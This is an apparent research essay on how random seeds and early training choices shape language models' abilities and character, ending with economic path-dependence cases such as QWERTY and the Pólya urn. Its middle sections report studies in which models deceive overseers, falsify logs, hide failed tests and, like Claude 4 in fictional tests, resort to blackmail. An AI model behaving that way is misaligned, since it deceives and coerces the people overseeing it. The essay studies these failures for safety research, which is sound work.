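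This bears on an old dispute. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and researchers disagree over whether the jumps are real or come from all-or-nothing scoring. Zhao and colleagues offer a third explanation. Let p be the chance that a run succeeds, and suppose that successful runs score 90 and failed ones 0. The average over seeds is 90p, and the standard deviation of a single run is

90 × √(p(1 − p)).

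As networks grow, the probability p that a run scores 90 rather than 0 may rise gradually from 0.1 to 0.9. The average score then rises smoothly from 9 to 81, but the median jumps from 0 to 90 when p passes one half. Someone who trains one model per size sees a jump at a size that depends partly on the seed. The standard deviation across runs is 27 points when p is 0.1, 45 at 0.5 and 27 at 0.9. Runs still fell into clusters when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with the highest loss on any one token, so the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation.

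The evidence from actual language models is less direct, because the researchers reset only part of a trained network, which is a milder change than training from scratch. They took Qwen2.5, a family of small open models, replaced the top of the network with random weights 80 times, and continued training each time on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions, the scores of the 0.5-billion-parameter runs split into two clusters, while the 1.5-billion-parameter runs reliably scored at about the level of random guessing or better. The lower cluster scored near zero because those models failed to give their answer in the required form, so much of the gap reflects format rather than knowledge.

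### Average scores and behaviour

Repeated runs of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which shape how a model behaves, give mixed results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on harmless questions and answers, with five seeds each, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each resulting model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

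Some of that range comes from random variation in the sampled answers. With 440 requests and a rate near 0.78, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of up to 0.02, so five tests of a single unchanged model could typically span 0.05. A range of 0.09 would be unusual from sampling alone, but Fraser and colleagues picked it out as the largest among many comparisons. Their firmer result is that fine-tuning made the model more harmful in every case, by an amount that depended on the seed.

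In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. After spending several weeks building new training sets to improve its accuracy, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than every data or recipe effect they had measured. One recipe effect of 6.9 points remained credible because it was measured across 15 separately trained models.

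Not every behaviour varied more than accuracy in this experiment. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the median length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, but 10%, 41% and 3% of their answers lacked the requested final line. Fine-tuning had reinforced Greek strongly and the final line much less, which may explain the difference, since a seed has little influence on a habit that nearly every training example reinforces.

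Habits closer to the character question seem to vary more between runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports how much a model's actions depended on the reasoning it wrote down. When reinforcement learning rewarded only accuracy, runs with three different seeds gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the sign changed. When it rewarded faithful reasoning, the results were +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The spread among the accuracy-only runs was larger than the difference between the averages for the two kinds of reward.

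In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it harmful on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each. Two models showed a significant effect with both seeds, and three showed one with only a single seed. The cut-off for significance somewhat exaggerates this inconsistency. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the three, got worse by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and by 2.06 with the other, but only the larger change counted as significant.

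### How many runs are enough

Three runs reveal very little about spread. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and n runs give an estimate s, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, 95% of that distribution lies between 0.0506 and 7.38. With s = 4.4 points, as in the Greek experiment, σ therefore lies between

4.4 × √(2/7.38) = 2.3 and 4.4 × √(2/0.0506) = 27.7.

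Ten runs with the same estimate would narrow the interval to between 3.0 and 8.0. Even the wide interval assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but two scores near 76 and one near 69 could just as well come from two clusters.

The interval also makes it hard to compare experiments. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.6 to 1.0 points across three reinforcement-learning runs of a 35-billion-parameter agent. The agent's training may still be no steadier than the Greek model's, because an estimate of 1.0 from three runs is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.5 to 6.3, which overlaps the Greek model's range. The agent's runs also shared one fine-tuned starting point, so they leave out any chance variation from the earlier stages.

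The number of runs needed to detect an effect follows from the same quantities. Suppose a researcher trains n models with each of two recipes. The difference between the two averages has variance σ²/n + σ²/n = 2σ²/n. To count as significant at the 5% level, an observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To pass that bar 90% of the time, the true effect Δ must lie another 1.28 standard errors above it. So Δ = 3.24 × √(2σ²/n), and

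n = 2 × (3.24σ/Δ)².

With a standard deviation (σ) of 4.4 points between runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos needed about 11 runs per recipe to detect an effect of 6.3 points. They needed about 40 to detect 3.2 points, since halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs. They didn't have the resources for either. Their estimate of σ was also so uncertain that the number needed for the larger effect could have been anything from 3 to about 400.

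Differences in yes-or-no outcomes are no easier to detect. In the invented example of candid and polished reports, polished reports raised the risk of deception from 10% to 50% under strict scoring. Detecting that increase takes 23 runs per option, calculated by replacing 2σ² with the sum of p(1 − p) for the two risks. Under lax scoring, where the risks were 40% and 60%, detecting the difference takes 126 runs per option.

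Published results often rest on few training runs. An earlier study reported that training a model briefly on artificial bracket languages cut the text it needed by 33%, but that figure came from one run at 1 billion parameters. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) tested the same idea with smaller models, six natural languages and three seeds. In 22 of 48 set-ups with the smallest models, some seeds showed a gain and others a loss. Every seed showed a gain in seven of the eight English set-ups, so the earlier study may be right that the method helps in English, even if the exact size of the reduction was due to luck.

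### One run per size

Forecasters care most about the largest models, but developers usually train those only once, which is too few runs to calculate a standard deviation. *ReScraper* (2026) measured variation between seeds only for its smallest model, with 400 million parameters, "following common practice" because pretraining is costly. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) ran every experiment once and repeated only the last tenth of one run, three times. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but all three repeats shared the first nine tenths of training, so this figure may well understate the full variance.

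In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models with ten different sets of starting weights and ten different data orders. The more the runs' scores differed on a test, the more a single run's score tended to vary between its last few checkpoints (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Someone with only one large run can therefore estimate ordinary run-to-run noise from its checkpoints. This method can't detect whether runs fall into two clusters, those that learn a skill and those that don't, because the last checkpoints of a run that failed to learn the skill would all score low and the noise would look small.

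The alternative is to measure the variance on small models and assume that it carries over. Some evidence supports this assumption. In PolyPythias, measures of the models' internal representations followed nearly the same course at every size, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. The KL study found that larger models agree more. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.0 points across three reinforcement-learning runs at 7 billion parameters and 0.5 or less at 32 billion. If that pattern continues, small models give an upper estimate of the variance in larger ones.

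Other results don't show variance shrinking as models grow. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained image generators with ten seeds per setting, and the relative spread in image quality stayed between about 1% and 2% at every size, with the smallest model varying least. The failed PolyPythias runs occurred only at the largest size. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Their largest model is about 1,600 times the size of the largest PolyPythias model. A forecaster who had repeated small training runs a thousand times might have seen almost no variance in this behaviour because the small models lacked it.

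Extrapolating from small models is reasonable for loss and for averages over many tests, which change smoothly with size and hardly depend on the seed. It is much riskier for a single skill or habit. An all-or-nothing trait varies most between runs at the model size where about half of the runs acquire it, and we can't tell from small models what that size is.

### Dates and characters

These results suggest, roughly, that one run can move the date of an Automated Coder very little. If a test average rises by 20 points a year, a run that scores half a point high by luck is nine days ahead of the trend. An ability that appears only past some threshold could delay one developer for longer, but several developers are unlikely to all miss it for long. If each of five companies has an independent 30% chance of reaching it with its next large run, the probability that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or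 17%, and after two rounds it is 3%. Since the first success is the best of many attempts, it can also come at a smaller scale than a typical success. A forecaster who extrapolates from one run per size may therefore put the date slightly late. The main danger is that forecasters mistake a lucky run for an acceleration.

A single run matters more for the character question, and there a steady average score is weak evidence that the next run will produce a model as honest as the last, because answer format and the link between reasoning and action varied so much between seeds. None of these experiments tested whether a model accurately reports work it has just done, so nobody can yet quantify the variance that matters most for this question.

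A developer could start to measure it by fine-tuning one pretrained model with many seeds, which costs far less than repeating the pretraining. If each run carried the independent 20% risk from the earlier example, 14 runs would give a 95% chance of at least one misleading model. Five runs without a misleading model would still be consistent with a risk as high as 45%. If the tendency had arisen by chance during pretraining, all 14 models could share it, in which case the experiment would show no variance.

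## How early choices in training shape the final model

A tendency that arises during pretraining matters to the final model's character only if it survives fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If it does, correcting it may mean repeating pretraining.

### Differences between runs and persistence within one

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 forum post, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger define path dependence broadly, as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. Their list of the forms it could take therefore includes run-to-run variance.

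Finished models may differ when only the random seed changes, or when two developers follow roughly the same approach but implement the details differently. The differences may form a continuous range, or the models may fall into a few distinct clusters. In a hypothetical case of clustering, each model answers five related questions either all with "yes" or all with "no".

Other properties concern a single run. A model may enter a cluster early and stay there. Its early circuits, which are groups of units that together carry out one task, may survive to the end, or more efficient ones may replace them. The final model may or may not be predictable from a half-trained one, and a small early intervention may or may not affect it.

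If clusters are stable, interventions become all-or-nothing. Take a number x that changes at each step by the rule

x ← x + 0.1(x − x³).

In a system that settles at either −1 or +1, a push of 0.9 from −1 has no lasting effect, because the system only reaches −0.1 and then returns to −1. A push of 1.1 takes it to +0.1, and it then settles permanently at +1.

Hebbar and Hubinger suspected that all these properties tend to occur together, but said they had no proof, and the properties could occur separately. If every seed starts x below zero, all runs end at −1, but one push of 1.1 would still change the result, much as the brief L1 penalty did in the small demonstration network. Or two clusters may look stable for most of training until a better circuit forms and replaces what was in both. A safety property that seemed settled would then disappear late in training.

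Hebbar and Hubinger ended with two simpler questions: how well does a half-trained model predict the final one, and how well does another run with slightly different settings predict it? Both predictions could be good, both could be poor, or only one could be good. Early accidents that stick should leave runs further apart, but they left open whether the two kinds of consistency are opposites.

| | Runs end alike | Runs end differently |
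|---|---|---|
| Half-trained model resembles the final one | The data lead every run to the same solution early | An early accident selects a solution, which then lasts |
| Half-trained model does not resemble the final one | A late change brings every run to the same solution | Noise late in training scatters the runs |

A developer who finds that ten finished models agree still doesn't know whether a safety test halfway through training is useful. A commenter on the post added that the answer probably varies between training processes. If so, developers could to some extent choose how path dependent their training is.

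### Disturbing one copy of a run

*The Butterfly Effect* measures how long a run remains easy to knock off course. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network up to a chosen time.
2. Copy it, and add a small disturbance to the weights of one copy.
3. Train both copies to the end with the same data, in the same order, and with the same random numbers.
4. Measure how far apart they have ended up.

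Earlier experiments trained the two copies on data in different orders from the moment of copying, which added new noise at every later step. Here the single disturbance accounts for the whole difference between the copies.

The main measure is the loss barrier. For final weights w and w′, it is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L(αw + (1 − α)w′) − αL(w) − (1 − α)L(w′).

Suppose two networks each have a loss of 0.1, but a network with weights halfway between theirs has a loss of 1.5. The loss barrier between them is then at least 1.4, and they lie in separate valleys of the loss landscape.

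The first experiments used a small image classifier. At the very start of training, a disturbance 0.01% the size of the starting weights led to a large barrier, and changing a single weight was enough to make the copies diverge. Just 0.5% of the way through training, the same disturbances had much less effect. By the halfway point, a disturbance had to be about 10% of the size of the starting weights to produce any barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in step size at the start made training steadier, but even together they did not remove the initial sensitivity.

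Two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order, and that difference in order alone would produce a barrier. The researchers searched for a reordering that would lower the barriers and found none, so the copies had probably learned different functions.

Pretrained networks were far more stable than randomly initialized ones, but longer pretraining did not always help. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of five tasks, the last checkpoint gave the highest barriers. Fine-tuning OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems also showed that more pretraining can reduce stability. These results count against the suggestion in *Speculative inferences* that longer pretraining makes fine-tuning more repeatable.

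Chance determines very early in training which valley the image classifier ends up in. The final model can still be hard to predict from an early checkpoint, because networks in the same valley can disagree on individual examples, and van der Wal and colleagues could reliably predict a language model's final performance only late in training. A model that is stable against one small disturbance may also not be stable against fine-tuning, which pushes the weights in much the same direction for thousands of steps.

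### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) to find out which stage of training a behaviour comes from. A model shows the framing effect, for example, if it prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They asked each question in a neutral form and in a form designed to trigger the bias, and scaled the difference between the answers to a score from −1 to 1.

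Itzhak and colleagues used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5's developers had fine-tuned it on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. They first repeated each model's own fine-tuning with three random seeds. The bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a general knowledge test did, and some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

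Averaging over the three seeds partly restored the original pattern. The averages correlated with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. These correlations account for only 24% and 35% of the variance, though Itzhak and colleagues call them strong.

The researchers then swapped the data, so that each pretrained model went through both kinds of fine-tuning, again with three seeds. If biases come from the fine-tuning data, models that share those data should have similar scores. If they come from pretraining, models that share a pretrained network should. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For each model it is

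s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to models in the same group and b the average distance to models in the other group. A score near 1 means tight, separate groups, and a score near 0 means that the grouping explains almost nothing.

| Grouping | Silhouette score | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
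| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |

Only the grouping by pretrained model was statistically significant here. When the researchers used 6,000 scores from individual scenarios instead of one score per bias, both groupings were significant, but the grouping by pretrained model still scored higher (0.066 versus 0.034). The main experiment used LoRA, which might have favoured pretraining because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. However, the researchers found the same pattern in versions of two other models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, that other people had fine-tuned without LoRA.

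Pretraining had a larger effect than fine-tuning data, but neither grouped the models tightly. Models from different pretrained networks were only 12% further apart than models from the same one, and models fine-tuned on different data were 4% further apart than models fine-tuned on the same data. OLMo and T5 differ in their data, design and size, and each was pretrained only once, so the measured effect of pretraining combines all these differences with chance variation between the two runs. A developer who wants to know which early decision to change therefore needs an experiment that varies one decision and keeps the rest the same.

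### Early lessons that lasted

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents about AIs that behave either well or badly. The researchers then described situations to the models and offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as deceiving an overseer. The model trained without these documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples and 51% for the model given bad ones.

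All the models then went through identical fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model without added documents chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the one with good examples 9%, so a difference of 25 percentage points remained after fine-tuning. But the model with bad examples, which was the worst before fine-tuning, ended up better than the one without added documents, so a ranking made before fine-tuning would have put those two in the wrong order. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

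The good examples did not have to come early. Adding them only in the last 1% of training before fine-tuning led to a final rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for adding them throughout. The researchers trained each version once, so the difference could be due to chance.

In one test, teaching a model values from the start of pretraining worked better than teaching them later. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added short first-person comments to about a tenth of the pretraining documents, judging each text by a written set of values. One model learned from these comments throughout pretraining, and another only in midtraining, the last stage before fine-tuning. Both then had identical fine-tuning. The early model followed the written values better and chose fewer risky actions in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, it led by about 4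 points among models with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points among models with 3 billion, which were also trained on five times as much text.

The late model resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) as well as the early ones or slightly better. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values of every model, but the early ones stayed ahead. The same training raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and starting early gave no clear protection. Timing therefore had a lasting effect on the models' values but little effect on their resistance to harmful requests.

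Adding safety material to pretraining as early as possible is not always best. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* With ordinary sampling, the later starts gave the safest models straight after pretraining, and a start at 20% held up best after fine-tuning on mathematics. A start at 0% was best when a filter discarded continuations that the model flagged as probably unsafe. A later start also meant less safety material in total, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

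The benefits of early training can also persist through reinforcement learning. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs that behave admirably. This cut the rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%, and the improvement from such documents persisted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic also reports that a similar training stage before fine-tuning reduced misbehaviour whether the fine-tuning used 1,250 examples or 80,000.

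### Early lessons that vanished

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) summarises earlier safety research as finding that behaviours learned in pretraining are harder to remove than those learned later. An experiment by Baines, Bostock and colleagues in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) shows that even a small change early in training can affect the final model.

In one experiment, models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Before fine-tuning, one model was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another on the same amount about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The early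 documents changed how often the models followed the charter by at least 82 percentage points.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with cases in which profit took priority over the charter. After this fine-tuning, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, so the early documents could have raised that rate by at most 13 percentage points.

The way training works makes this less surprising. If a model gives the right answer a probability of p, training on that example pushes up the model's score for that answer in proportion to 1 − p, so the push is 90 times stronger at p = 0.1 than at p = 0.99. Once a model handles the 8,028 unchanged examples correctly, they hardly push at all, and they favour neither motive. The 164 others all push towards profit, and they push hard because the charter model initially gets most of them wrong. Early lessons can therefore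 persist if later examples don't favour one motive over another. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* reports a related effect, in which prominent features that a model has already learned inhibit the formation of new values.

In conversation, the charter model discussed and endorsed the charter's rules about as often after the 164 conflicting examples as without them. A developer who only asked the two versions about their values would have expected them to behave the same way. Most conditions were run with a single seed, but the drop also appeared in other models and with other amounts of early training.

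Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One version was trained on good examples, one on bad examples and one on neither, and all three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. The versions still ranked in the expected order on the original multiple-choice questions, but their average scores did not differ significantly when they acted as agents. The version trained on good examples did best on a test of falsifying logs, which is close to the character question, but worst on a test of checking a long document.

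OpenAI's results need not contradict Anthropic's. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic used documents about their own model's principles, whereas OpenAI used a fixed set of fictional scenarios and no safety training. Nobody has yet tested the effect of each difference separately.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) shows one way to preserve an early lesson. Simulated networks first learned a rule of conduct, then entered an environment that pushed them to break it to complete a task. Networks that learned only from new experience went from breaking the rule less than 1% of the time to breaking it 99.9% of the time. A network that also kept training on its old examples broke it at most 0.01% of the time. This is not strictly path dependence, because the early examples remain part of the later training, but it may be the more dependable method. Minder and colleagues reversed most of the damage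 from their chemistry training by mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples.

### Honest reports and rival developers

For the character question, these experiments suggest checking first whether later training covers the situation. Suppose a model comes out of pretraining inclined to report its failures. If the scoring program then rewards even a small number of reports that hide a failed test, those reports could overturn the habit, as the 164 conflicting examples did. Reliable scoring could correct a bad habit in the same way. In situations that later training does not cover, the early habit is more likely to determine what the model does.

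Claude 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail when it acted as an agent in fictional tests. Its safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, and Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail mainly to gaps in that training, which left the model to fall back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. An AI that automates a company's coding will often face tasks unlike any in its training, so its pretraining could affect its behavior more than ordinary tests suggest.

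Testing a half-trained model for honesty is useful as a warning, but a good result doesn't guarantee that the finished model will be honest. The developer has to repeat the test after every later stage and check what the model does as well as what it says about itself.

Hebbar and Hubinger pointed out that strong path dependence would make it harder for different developers to get consistent results, because small differences in procedure would matter. In some respects, though, models turn out alike. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared three network designs with six seeds each and found that their behaviour developed through similar phases. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), changing the order of the training text affected how long models spent in each phase, but not which phases they went through.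 Models from several companies also used blackmail in the tests that Claude 4 failed, perhaps because they were all trained on similar stories about AI.

Models that go through similar training phases can still develop different characters. OLMo and T5 kept partly different biases after the same fine-tuning, and replacing 2% of the examples reversed the charter model's behavior. Developers should expect their models to have similar lapses where safety training is limited, and to behave less similarly where behavior depends on each developer's own fine-tuning data.

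A forecaster can express this as a correlation, ρ, between the outcomes at two developers. If each has a probability p of producing a misleading model, the probability that both do is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two developers' models each have a 20% chance of being dishonest, the chance that both are dishonest is 4% if the outcomes are independent, 12% if their correlation (ρ) is 0.5, and 20% if they always coincide. At ρ = 0.5, learning that one model is honest lowers the risk for the other from 20% to 10%. To estimate ρ, researchers would have to give the same test of honest reporting to models from many developers, which none of these experiments did.

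## How early choices shape the course of the field

Several developers may produce similar models because each made the same choice independently, or because one developer's choice made the same choice cheaper for the others. In the second case, a minor event at one company can affect a whole industry for decades. The best-studied examples come from older technologies such as typewriters and railways, and economists still disagree about what they show.

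### How a small lead grows

An option has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive as more people choose it. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economist Paul David (1985) argued that increasing returns explain why most keyboards use the QWERTY layout. In the years around 1870, Christopher Sholes repeatedly rearranged the keys of his typewriter because the metal arms that carried the letters kept jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States still had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and some rival typewriters had no such arms.

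Touch typing came next, and it used Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typing arms also began to offer the layout.

The benefit that typists and offices gave each other is a network effect. Learning benefits producers, because engineers get better at whatever they build most. Douglas Puffert's survey of the economic literature, *Path dependence*, gives the example of civilian nuclear reactors, most of which share a design adapted from submarines. On one account, Cold War politics hurried the design into use, and the experience engineers then gained with it kept it ahead. Sunk investment is money or effort that nobody can recover, such as a typist's months of practice. Switching costs are what a user would have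 to spend or give up to change now. In the 1890s manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a new one, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, put increasing returns into a simple model. Customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. With the numbers in Puffert's version, a customer who prefers B gets

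8 + 0.1a from technology A, or 10 + 0.1b from technology B,

where a and b are the numbers of earlier customers who chose each one. For a customer who prefers A, the 8 and the 10 change places.

At first, each customer buys whichever product they prefer, A or B. Once either product is 21 sales ahead, its popularity outweighs the difference in taste, and every later customer buys it. Until then, each sale is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. If A leads by d sales, its chance of winning is (21 + d)/42. A contest that starts level lasts 21² = 441 customers on average. If the first ten customers all happen to prefer A, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 74%.

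Getting a customer who prefers B to choose it would then take a subsidy of at least 0.1L − 2, where L is A's lead. This minimum is 1 unit at a lead of 30 and 98 units at a lead of 1,000, which fits Arthur's conclusion that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily change the outcome. Arthur had also questioned whether accurate economic prediction is possible under increasing returns in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In this model, a forecaster can predict that one technology will take over, and roughly when, but not which one.

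### The Pólya urn

Increasing returns do not always lead to monopoly. The same-colour urn from the earlier example, known as the Pólya urn, starts with one red and one blue ball and gains another ball of whichever colour is drawn. If the balls represent customers and the colours technologies, each new customer copies a randomly chosen earlier customer.

The sequence red-red-blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Red-blue-red and blue-red-red each have probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The probability of exactly two reds in three draws is therefore 1/4. No reds, one red and three reds each have probability 1/4 as well. For any number of draws n, every count of reds from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1). In the long run, the share of red is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which gives it a variance of 1/12.

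After n draws, the average remaining variance is 1/(6(n + 2)). The draws so far have settled this fraction of the original variance:

n / (n + 2).

In a Pólya urn that starts with one ball of each of two colors, each ball drawn is returned along with another of the same color. The first draw accounts for one third of the variance in the final share of each color, the first ten for five sixths, and the first hundred for 98%. The hundredth draw is still random, but it has little effect because it adds one ball to an urn that already holds 101.

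The later someone tries to change the result, the larger the intervention they need. When the urn holds one ball of each colour, adding one red ball raises red's expected long-run share from one half to two thirds. Once it holds 500 of each, the same increase takes 500 extra red balls.

David had in mind a more extreme urn, in which returns increase without limit and one colour's share approaches 100%. This happens, for example, if a colour's chance is proportional to the square of its number of balls. Two reds and one blue then give red a chance of 4/5 instead of 2/3.

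A record of draws can't prove that early chance mattered. Suppose an urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. Suppose also that a coin has a fixed probability of heads, picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 before the first toss. Every sequence of tosses has the same probability as the matching sequence of draws. For example, heads, heads, tails and red, red, black each have probability 1/12. The draws determine the urn's long-run share of red, whereas the coin's long-run share of heads is set before the first toss. A forecaster faces accumulated chance with the urn and ignorance of a fixed quantity with the coin, but can't tell from the data which case applies. Only an intervention can distinguish them. Adding a red ball to the urn changes the odds of every later draw, while turning the coin to heads by hand once has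 no effect on later tosses.

Real markets have the same ambiguity. When a product's share rises and then holds steady, early buyers may have attracted later ones, or the product may have been better all along.

### Lasting effects and costly mistakes

David believed that competition had settled on the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis showed that the experiments were dubious, as Puffert recounts, and pointed to studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates the advantage at about 10%.

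In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis use the contest between the video formats VHS and Betamax to distinguish three degrees of path dependence.

- **First degree:** an early choice lasts but does no harm. VHS's victory would be an example if the two formats were equally good.
- **Second degree:** people later regret the choice but could not have known better. This would apply if Betamax had proved superior only after VHS had won.
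- **Third degree:** people could have recognised and reached a better outcome at an acceptable cost, but did not. This could happen if most buyers preferred Betamax and each wrongly thought the others wanted VHS.

Liebowitz and Margolis consider the first two kinds of path dependence common and no challenge to standard economics. They doubt that the third is common, because anyone who sees a better option has a reason to bring it about. In another of Arthur's examples, A gives its first customer a payoff of 10 and each later customer 0.1 more than the one before, while B starts at 4 and adds 0.3 each time. Customers who look only at their own payoff all pick A, although B would give higher payoffs after 30 sales. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that B's owner could sell below cost at first and raise the price later. With these numbers, compensating the first 30 customers for choosing B would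 take 93 units, which equals B's total advantage to the next 31.

The remedy requires an owner who can foresee the payoffs, but no one owned railway gauges, and few early builders foresaw long-distance traffic between regions. George Stephenson took the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the mining tramway where he had learned his trade, and over half the world's railways now use it. His rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester line had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Many engineers today would prefer a wider gauge but do not think it worth the cost of converting existing track.

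The best candidate for third-degree path dependence in Puffert's survey is Britain's fleet of small coal wagons. Research he cites found that larger wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But many separate collieries owned the wagons, and a railway would have saved little until most of the small ones were gone. They stayed in use until the government nationalised the coal industry and the railways after the Second World War. Nobody has shown that reforming the ownership rules earlier would have been worth the cost, which Liebowitz and Margolis's definition requires.

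QWERTY's success may also owe less to accident than David thought. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay counted how often *A Tale of Two Cities* pairs letters whose metal arms were neighbours and so prone to jam. On an 1896 Remington there were 158 such pairs with QWERTY, 9,649 with an alphabetical layout and 5,099 with Dvorak. Kay concludes that QWERTY won on technical merit. His counts are good evidence that the layout suited the early machines, but they do not explain why it stayed in use after jamming stopped being a problem. A lasting effect of a problem that no longer exists is path dependence, whatever the reason for the original choice.

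David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that path dependence is a property of a process, and that the efficiency of the result is a separate question. He used "lock-in" for the region around a stable state, which a system leaves only when something outside it changes, as when microwave transmission undermined the established regulation of American telephone companies. He also objected that a mistake that is too expensive to correct can still have been avoidable at the start, which is what matters to someone about to choose.

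### The hardware lottery

Early choices may have locked in some AI methods, as they did the QWERTY keyboard layout. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Her main example is the long neglect of deep neural networks, which are networks with many layers. Researchers invented backpropagation, a method for calculating how each weight affects the loss, in 1963 and reinvented it twice by 1988, so the idea hardly depended on one person. But the processors of the time were poor at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. Deep networks took off only after researchers in the 2000s turned to graphics chips, which were designed for video games and animation. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to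 classify cats. A year later, researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

Because the task stayed the same, the cat experiments are good evidence that hardware changes the resources an idea requires, but they are weaker evidence that hardware determines which ideas succeed. Larger collections of training images and better training methods arrived in the same period, and nobody can test how neural networks would have fared with graphics chips in the 1990s. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to work out whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her examples may also be unrepresentative, since an idea that failed for lack of hardware looks like a bad idea until someone revives it. Neural networks did recover, so her best case shows a delay of decades rather than permanent exclusion.

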